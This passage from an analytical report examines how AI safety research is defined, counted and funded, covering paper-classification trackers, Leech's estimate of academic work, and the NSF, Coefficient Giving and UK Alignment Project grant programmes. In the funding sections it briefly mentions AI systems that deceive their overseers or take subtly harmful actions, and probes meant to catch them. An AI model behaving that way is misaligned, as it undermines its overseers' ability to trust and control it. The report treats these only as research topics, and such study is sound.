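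However, the same 28 papers weaken the argument from severity. The other papers with the narrow label are often only indirectly connected to catastrophe, and some are further from any injury than the study of detoxified models is. The severity of the worst risks is a reason to fund work on them, but it doesn't explain why a study of a toy network should count as safety when a study of a harmful safety filter doesn't.

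In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose dropping the restriction to catastrophic risks and counting a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This would bring in most work on bias and privacy but not all of AI ethics, since questions about legitimate power, or justice for people already harmed, are not mainly about preventing harm. They also object that, under the narrow definition, two teams could run similar experiments on today's models and only the one that wrote about future catastrophe would count as doing safety research. The label would then favour people who already hold the community's views.

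They anticipate the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophic risk. They reply that work on such risk would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it did more to reduce harm. They suspect it would not come first. This answer requires funders and reviewers to compare a measured harm today with a disputed chance of disaster later, and the two sides can't agree on that comparison. Their definition also depends on a project's aim, which is hard to judge from an abstract.

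Critics of the narrow field make the related complaint that attention to speculative disasters draws people and money away from present harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Paper counts give it only limited support. In Silva and Oduro's data, the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and their share of all papers stayed at 5 to 7 per cent. Safety research did not visibly displace ethics research at the conferences, though ethics might have grown faster without it.

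The label has more direct consequences inside companies. Most developers' safety frameworks require action when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability in weapons, cyberattacks or escaping control, but have no such trigger for racial discrimination. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for mandatory review, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Companies can evidently write such rules, but whether they all should depends on which harms justify a halt, and that can't be determined from the co-authorship network or the word counts.

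### Research that both fields could share

People who disagree about the definition could still work together. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. They also suggest that the two fields exchange methods. Interpretability tools could help audit a model for discrimination, and ethics researchers' experience of involving the public in design could help safety researchers decide whose values an AI system should follow.

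AI safety and AI ethics researchers have already shared some methods, without much credit. Vig and colleagues used activation patching to study gender bias in 2020, and safety researchers later took up the method. Sun and colleagues then used it to study racial bias, but where they introduce it, they cite papers from 2022 onwards and not the 2020 work.

The third proposal is a shared benchmark that would require a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat different groups fairly. For a detoxified model, one half could measure how often it still produces abuse, and the other how much worse it has become at African American English. A developer could not then raise a model's score with a stricter filter that makes the model work less well for some users.

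## Authors, institutions and funders behind safety papers

The creators of the AI Safety Research Tracker checked whether the papers they had classed as safety came from the safety community's own organisations or from researchers its donors pay. They found such a connection for fewer than one in six of the 2026 papers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argued that a narrow definition of safety favours people who already hold the community's views. If so, most papers with the safety label should have such a connection.

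### How the Tracker assigns a paper to an organisation

Titles and abstracts were not enough to identify who was behind the work, so the Tracker obtained the full text of about 2,300 safety papers. It searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on its list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked each match and recorded it as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention.

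The model also chose the paper's primary organisation, the one that presumably led the work. A company qualifies only if its own researchers lead the paper. Fellowship programmes qualify more easily, because they count as the paper's host even if they appear only in the acknowledgements. One such programme, MATS, matches people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

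Suppose a doctoral student at a university that isn't on the list writes a paper on lie detection. Her mentor, who works at Google DeepMind, is the last author, and the acknowledgements thank MATS for a fellowship grant. The table shows how the Tracker's rules would probably treat this invented paper and three variations.

| Version of the paper | Primary organisation | Listed affiliation |
|---|---|---|
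| As described | MATS | Google DeepMind |
| No fellowship | None | Google DeepMind |
| No fellowship, mentor at Mila instead | Mila | Mila |
| No fellowship, lead author at Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |

The student did most of the work in the first three versions, but her university gets no credit for it. The third version shows a bias that the Tracker's creators admit. They were deliberately lax when assigning papers to organisations other than companies, so some papers count as led by Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, although its members only co-authored or mentored them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't get this credit when their staff mentor a paper.

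### Two rankings of the same papers

MATS was the primary organisation on the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind leads with 107, ahead of OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* attributes the difference to company researchers often co-authoring or mentoring work that others lead. Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107 papers, and its staff contributed to 65 led by others.

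The order at the top of the first ranking isn't reliable. If Mila members were only mentors or co-authors on five of Mila's 46 papers, a stricter rule would put Google DeepMind ahead of Mila. MATS's place also depends partly on the rule about fellowships. Its fellows often work with mentors from other organisations, so a reader could reasonably credit many of its 48 papers to the mentor's employer or the fellow's university.

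The first ranking suits a funder who wants to know which programmes get new research started. The second is better for judging the companies' influence over safety research, because a senior co-author can shape a paper's topic and framing without leading it. Adding the two together would count many papers twice.

Organisations can also get papers counted as AI safety research by including them in their publication lists. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, advised the maker of another collection of safety papers to add everything on several organisations' lists. He thought this would increase the collection from 200 papers to between 400 and 500, and that all the additions were AI safety papers. Labelling papers by the community they come from would catch safety work that keyword searches miss, but it would also bring in any side project that one of these organisations had listed.

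### The shrinking share of the dedicated organisations

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tracked organisation or funder behind them. In 2026, the figure was 150 (16 per cent) of the 954 papers whose full text the Tracker's creators could retrieve. Nine papers are too few for the 2019 share to mean much by itself, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 86 per cent.

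*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports a verified connection for about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers. The share was about a third before 2026 (450 of 1,350 papers) and about 16 per cent in 2026 (150 of 950). The Tracker's creators describe the share as "slightly shrinking", but by this calculation it was about half the earlier average in 2026. They estimate that they missed around 10 per cent of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 or 18 per cent.

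Most of the growth therefore came from people without a traceable connection to the safety community. Some are probably academics who started working on jailbreaks or alignment training once language models became the main subject of machine learning. Others may have read the forums or taken a safety course without joining any organisation on the list. The Tracker's creators concluded that future efforts should improve the quality and relevance of work by researchers already interested in safety, not just increase the number of papers and researchers.

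Philanthropic money is much more concentrated. Authors thank Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, in 120 papers. The next two philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 and the Future of Life Institute with 8. But 120 papers are only about 5 per cent of the safety papers that the Tracker counts, so defining the field by Open Philanthropy's grants would leave out nearly all of it.

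### What acknowledgements leave out

The 120 papers are probably an undercount. The Tracker's search covered only the first part of the acknowledgements, so it could miss an acknowledgement in an appendix. Some support is never acknowledged at all. Coefficient Giving offers general support to research organisations and start-up money for new academic laboratories, and a researcher whose salary comes from such a grant may not think to name the donor in every paper.

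Open Philanthropy rebranded in 2025, and several government institutes have also changed their names, so a search list needs both the old and new names. Joint programmes are harder to trace. Open Philanthropy helped pay for a US government programme on safe learning systems, but if an author thanks only the government agency, the acknowledgement won't show Open Philanthropy's support.

An acknowledgement also reveals little about how the authors used the money. The same sentence might refer to three years of salary or a few thousand dollars of computing, and the authors might have finished most of the work before the grant arrived. The acknowledgement doesn't establish their motive either. The Tracker's creators themselves have a tie to the safety community, because BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, supported their project with a grant.

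The Tracker's creators looked for funders only in papers they had already classed as safety, which is the most serious gap for the question of labels. Any study that Open Philanthropy funded but the classifier put under reliability or general capabilities would be missing from the 120. Searching all 55,794 papers for funders would show how much work funded as safety is classed as something else.

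### Leech's estimate of unlabelled academic work

Conversely, people outside the community may do useful safety work without calling it that. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, tried to estimate how much, in response to claims that hardly anyone worked on the problem. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had said in 2017 that fewer than 100 people did, and in 2019 that annual spending on AI safety, or on the worst biological risks, was below $50 million.

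Leech separated the dedicated safety field from everyone else, defining it as research centred on effective altruism, including the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. He judged that perhaps a third of this research took place at universities, and he counted that third only with the dedicated field to avoid counting it twice. He asked about the remaining academics, who work on subjects such as robustness and transparency for their own reasons.

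His argument has two steps. Some work on making AI more capable also makes today's systems safer, since a model that noise can easily break is both unsafe and not very good. Some work on today's systems will in turn help with much more advanced ones. In simplified notation, the share of academic AI research that is relevant to the long-term problem is

$R = l \, (c \, o + s)$

Here $c$ is the share of research that aims at capabilities, $o$ is the part of that research that also helps short-term safety, $s$ is the share that aims at short-term safety directly, and $l$ is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. Leech multiplied $R$ by the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at 84,000 to 103,000. He then discounted the result by 80 per cent, so five units of this work count as much as one unit of dedicated work.

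An example with invented shares shows how the model behaves. Take 90,000 academics, and let $c$ be 80 per cent, $o$ 5 per cent, $s$ 2 per cent and $l$ 10 per cent. Then

$R = 0.1 \times (0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.02) = 0.006$

That is equivalent to 540 people, or 108 after the discount. For comparison, Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of them full-time researchers. A survey of the field's work in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. Based on these numbers, academics who never use the safety label contribute about as much as those who do.

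The result depends heavily on $l$. If only 1 per cent of short-term safety work carries over, the estimate falls from 108 people to 11, and if none does, it falls to zero. No one can measure $l$ yet, because the advanced systems it refers to didn't exist in 2020 and may turn out quite different from those academics were studying. Leech gave reasons to think it isn't zero. For example, transparency was a central part of 6 of the 11 proposals for aligning advanced AI in one recent survey, and many academics were publishing on it.

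He also made several choices that lower the estimate. He left out industry, every discipline except computer science, and the best-known academic safety centres. He gave academia no credit for training students or influencing policy. As a check, he looked for real examples, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning alignment or artificial general intelligence.

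### Objections to the estimate

One experienced safety researcher agreed that academics contribute something but thought the 80 per cent discount was too small. In his view, alignment needs people who are trying to solve it, and research with another aim will probably miss the central problems. He guessed that the dedicated community did about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value. If the 100 dedicated researchers in the example above produce 70 per cent of the value, the 540 others produce as much as 43 dedicated researchers would. That implies a discount of 92 per cent.

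He also noticed that Leech had listed nine academic contributions over two decades, and then two from the dedicated community in a single year that seemed more important. Leech replied that the nine were only examples he had come across. That is fair, but it makes the list a weak check. Leech described his own knowledge of academic AI as shallow, so he could have missed many other contributions.

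Another objection was that mainstream research may also do harm, because a paper that makes a model both more robust and more useful may speed the arrival of dangerous systems more than it improves their safety. Leech's model counts only the benefit. He accepted in his notes that an additional academic would probably advance capabilities more than alignment, so the estimate doesn't by itself justify paying more academics to work on AI.

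A single discount also hides large differences between subjects. Critch (2020) scored each area separately in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, and called the scores entirely subjective. He gave robustness to unfamiliar data 1 out of 10 for helpfulness in preventing human extinction, and the theory of rational agents 3. He scored their neglect in 2020 at 3 and 8 respectively. If he was right, academics were concentrating on one of the less helpful areas. There can then be serious gaps even when the total amount of safety work is large, because one safety method can replace a neglected one only if both solve the same problem.

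Leech later wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", which seems about right. It is hard to believe that tens of thousands of researchers would produce nothing useful, and patching and steering vectors are two clear examples of useful work that began in language research with no link to the safety community. But we can't tell from the numbers whether the academic contribution is a tenth of the dedicated field's or several times as large.

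### What the estimate means for neglectedness

Funders in this community favour neglected problems because the first few researchers on a problem usually each achieve more than the thousandth. A common assumption is that the value of adding one more researcher is proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number already working on the problem. Adding someone when $N$ is 100 is therefore worth about twice as much as when $N$ is 208, the total in the invented example. Leech's estimate could thus halve the apparent value of joining the field.

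It need not change how AI safety ranks against other problems, though. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours pointed out that nearly every cause gets unintended help. Most progress on ageing probably comes from biomedical researchers who aren't studying ageing itself. His organisation usually counts only direct effort and allows for the rest when it judges how easy a problem is to solve. The ranking would change only if AI safety got more unintended help than most causes do. Leech didn't think his estimate changed the priority of AI safety either, because safety research remained tiny next to the investment in making AI more capable.

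Even counting the dedicated field requires judgement about labels. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts staff at a list of organisations, and its author had to guess what fraction of the people at each non-technical organisation worked on safety. A reader asked why the non-technical list included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, which also have safety or governance teams, and the author agreed to add more of these companies. Because the count depends on which organisations are included, the starting value of $N$ is uncertain even before anyone adds unlabelled academics.

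Leech also predicted that ordinary academic incentives could eventually make the dedicated community's share small. The Tracker's 2026 figures fit this prediction, as 804 of the 954 papers had no tracked organisation or funder. But the figures don't test his main claim, because they cover papers that a classifier labelled as safety from their abstracts, and the work he had in mind would mostly fall into the reliability and general classes.

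### What three funding programmes count as safety research

Funders have to reject applications, so they can't leave the definition of safety research open as people debating on a forum can. Three large programmes each defined it differently.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American computer science, opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. The programme had a planned budget of $20 million over two years, with grants of up to $1.5 million for research at American universities and non-profit organisations. NSF's call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), covers robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare extreme events and safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings. Its examples of relevant systems come from medicine, finance, criminal justice and self-driving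 vehicles. This scope is close to the broad definition of safety, and much of the work would count as reliability research under the narrow one.

NSF also excluded projects that raise safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy. This rule addresses the same problem as the test for safetywashing that Ren and colleagues published a year later. NSF ruled out "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries" as well. Applicants would have had to seek funding elsewhere for most research on attacks and defences, although both narrow counts include much of it as safety research.

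Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, took almost the opposite approach in its 2025 call for technical research. The *Request for Proposals* lists 21 areas in five groups, the first of which is adversarial machine learning, and jailbreaks are among the fund's favourite topics. Applicants could ask for $50,000 to $5 million out of roughly $40 million. The fund's motivation was the narrow concern that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them, and it warned applicants that "we may ask you to connect your proposal to these motivations".

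The UK's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025, is narrower in purpose but more open to different methods. The institute's *How to apply* limits the fund to "research which contributes to AI alignment and control". Projects must address one of two questions in *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. Teams anywhere in the world could apply, whether independent or from universities, start-ups or non-profits. The institute organised its questions by discipline and invited proposals from anyone who saw a connection to their own research.

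| Programme | Money | What qualifies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned, up to $1.5 million each | Safety of systems with learned parts, without adversaries | Archived |
| Coefficient Giving, technical call | About $40 million planned, $50,000 to $5 million each | 21 areas tied to misaligned AI | Closed in 2025 |
| UK Alignment Project | Over £27 million awarded, £50,000 to £1 million each | Alignment and control, any discipline | Closed |

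The invented probe paper would have had a different chance of funding from each funder. Coefficient Giving listed almost exactly this project, under "activation monitoring", as a way to catch an AI taking subtly harmful actions. The researchers could have presented the probe to the Alignment Project as a way to stop a system that is trying to deceive its overseers. For NSF, they would also have had to name the complete system the probe protects, state precisely what "safe" means for that system, and test their safety claim.

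All three funders could truthfully say that they pay for safety research, but their calls differ in what they cover. A paper on jailbreaks would fit Coefficient Giving's call but not NSF's. A study of how well a medical classifier works on scans from a hospital absent from its training data would fit NSF's call and probably neither of the others.

### What happened to the money

NSF later announced awards of $10.9 million, which Cooper (2024) reports went to 11 projects, or about $1 million each. The programme took its last applications in January 2024, and NSF now lists it as archived. According to Transformer, American federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, which leaves most organisations in the field dependent on donors who worry about advanced AI.

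Coefficient Giving is the largest of these donors. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, it had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI". The technical call closed in April 2025, with a few months' grace for late and revised applications. Coefficient Giving closed a separate call on AI governance in January 2026 and moved staff towards looking for gaps themselves. Its call for training, events and other ways to build up the field is still open, but isn't meant mainly for direct research. In 2026 Coefficient Giving also began looking for people to found "ambitious AI safety initiatives" through *Project Tailwind*.

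The Alignment Project grew through outside contributions. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), the UK government announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries, and said that a second round would follow. The first round averages about £450,000 per project. A second round now looks doubtful, because the UK AI Security Institute says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

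The project's funders include companies whose models the research is about. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also in the coalition. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant doesn't influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects that can go ahead. The institute's instructions to applicants allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria. Both can be true, since OpenAI's money came after the experts had reviewed the proposals, but a contributor to a later round could have more influence on selection.

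The people who write calls for proposals overlap with the people who apply. MATS, first in the Tracker's ranking of leading organisations, also places fellows in Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists processing incoming proposals and drafting part of a future call among the fellows' possible tasks. One of their mentors used to be a scientist at Apollo Research. Such exchanges are common in small fields, and a grants officer who has done the research can judge it better. But they also let a small group decide which topics a call includes under the safety label. Coefficient Giving said its 21 areas were biased towards those its evaluators knew.

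Other funders use different words for similar work. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences offered grants that could reach or exceed $5 million for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* does not have "safety" in the title, although a year earlier Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* had referred applicants to a Schmidt programme called SAFE-AI. Thinking Machines Lab does use the word in its title, *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). The company offers up to $50,000 in credits for its own training service. One project it suggests is improving a model's skill at defending computers more than its skill at attacking them, which could easily be classed as security or capabilities research.

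### Governments rename their institutes

In 2025 the British and US governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

*Wired* reported in March 2025 that the American government had also revised its research agreement with the institute's outside partners. The new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills partners were expected to have, and it made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. A partner who signed it would have had a reason to drop those terms from a proposal, and perhaps to choose another subject.

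In Britain, the new name had less effect on what the institute funded. The first scheme it announced after the change was a £5 million Challenge Fund. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* presents the fund as a matter of national security, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes its subject as "AI safety and security". An earlier programme, which kept the name Systemic AI Safety Grants, gave about £4 million to 20 projects on what happens when hospitals, energy grids and other services come to rely on AI, according to Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*. The Alignment Project started five months after the institute dropped "safety" from its name.

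A researcher who searched institute names for "AI safety" would therefore find less government support after 2025, even though British spending on alignment rose. The American centre hasn't entirely abandoned the subject either. Transformer described Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on human feedback, as the centre's head of safety.

### Did the money change the research or its description?

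Researchers who need a grant can fit a funder's call for safety research by studying something new or by describing their existing work in the funder's words. Relabelling existing work increases the amount of work counted as safety research, but only new work adds to the research itself.

There is good evidence that funders influence how researchers describe their work. NSF required every proposal's title to begin with "SLES", the programme's acronym, and returned any proposal without a section headed "Safety Plan". Coefficient Giving asks applicants to connect their work to its motivations, so a researcher who studies probes for other reasons would have to write about misaligned AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe also attribute the spread of the word "mechanistic" partly to grants. If wording written for a funder remains in the published abstract, it can change how a classifier labels the paper.

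There is less evidence that funding changed the research itself. Coefficient Giving wrote that it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do valuable work, but it gave no figures and is not a neutral judge of its own success. The UK institute asked applicants to its Challenge Fund for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", but every applicant has a reason to claim that their work meets this condition.

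Some rules make it harder for a team to relabel its work without changing it. NSF's larger grants required experiments on a learning system, a condition that a team can't meet by rewriting an abstract. At the Alignment Project, shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with a researcher assigned by the institute, so the institute could influence the research plan as well as the wording. OpenAI's contribution probably changed neither, because it paid for projects that other people had already designed and reviewed, though it may have determined whether those projects happened.

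The Tracker's figures can't show whether a safety grant changed a laboratory's subject or only its abstracts. If a laboratory gets a safety grant and then publishes two papers that the Tracker classes as safety, both are counted as new safety papers with a tracked funder in either case.

A comparison between funded and narrowly rejected applicants would be much more informative. Reviewers would have to read the methods as well as the abstracts, before and after the decision. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

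| Share of papers | Funded, before | Funded, after | Rejected, before | Rejected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract mentions misaligned AI | 20% | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Experiments test for it | 20% | 40% | 20% | 30% |

Both groups would have moved 10 points on each measure without the grant, so the money would account for 40 points of the change in wording but only 10 points of the change in research. The comparison works only if the two groups were similar at the start, so the rejected applicants should be those who narrowly missed out. The Alignment Project scored its applications in two stages, so the UK institute should already have the names and rankings needed.
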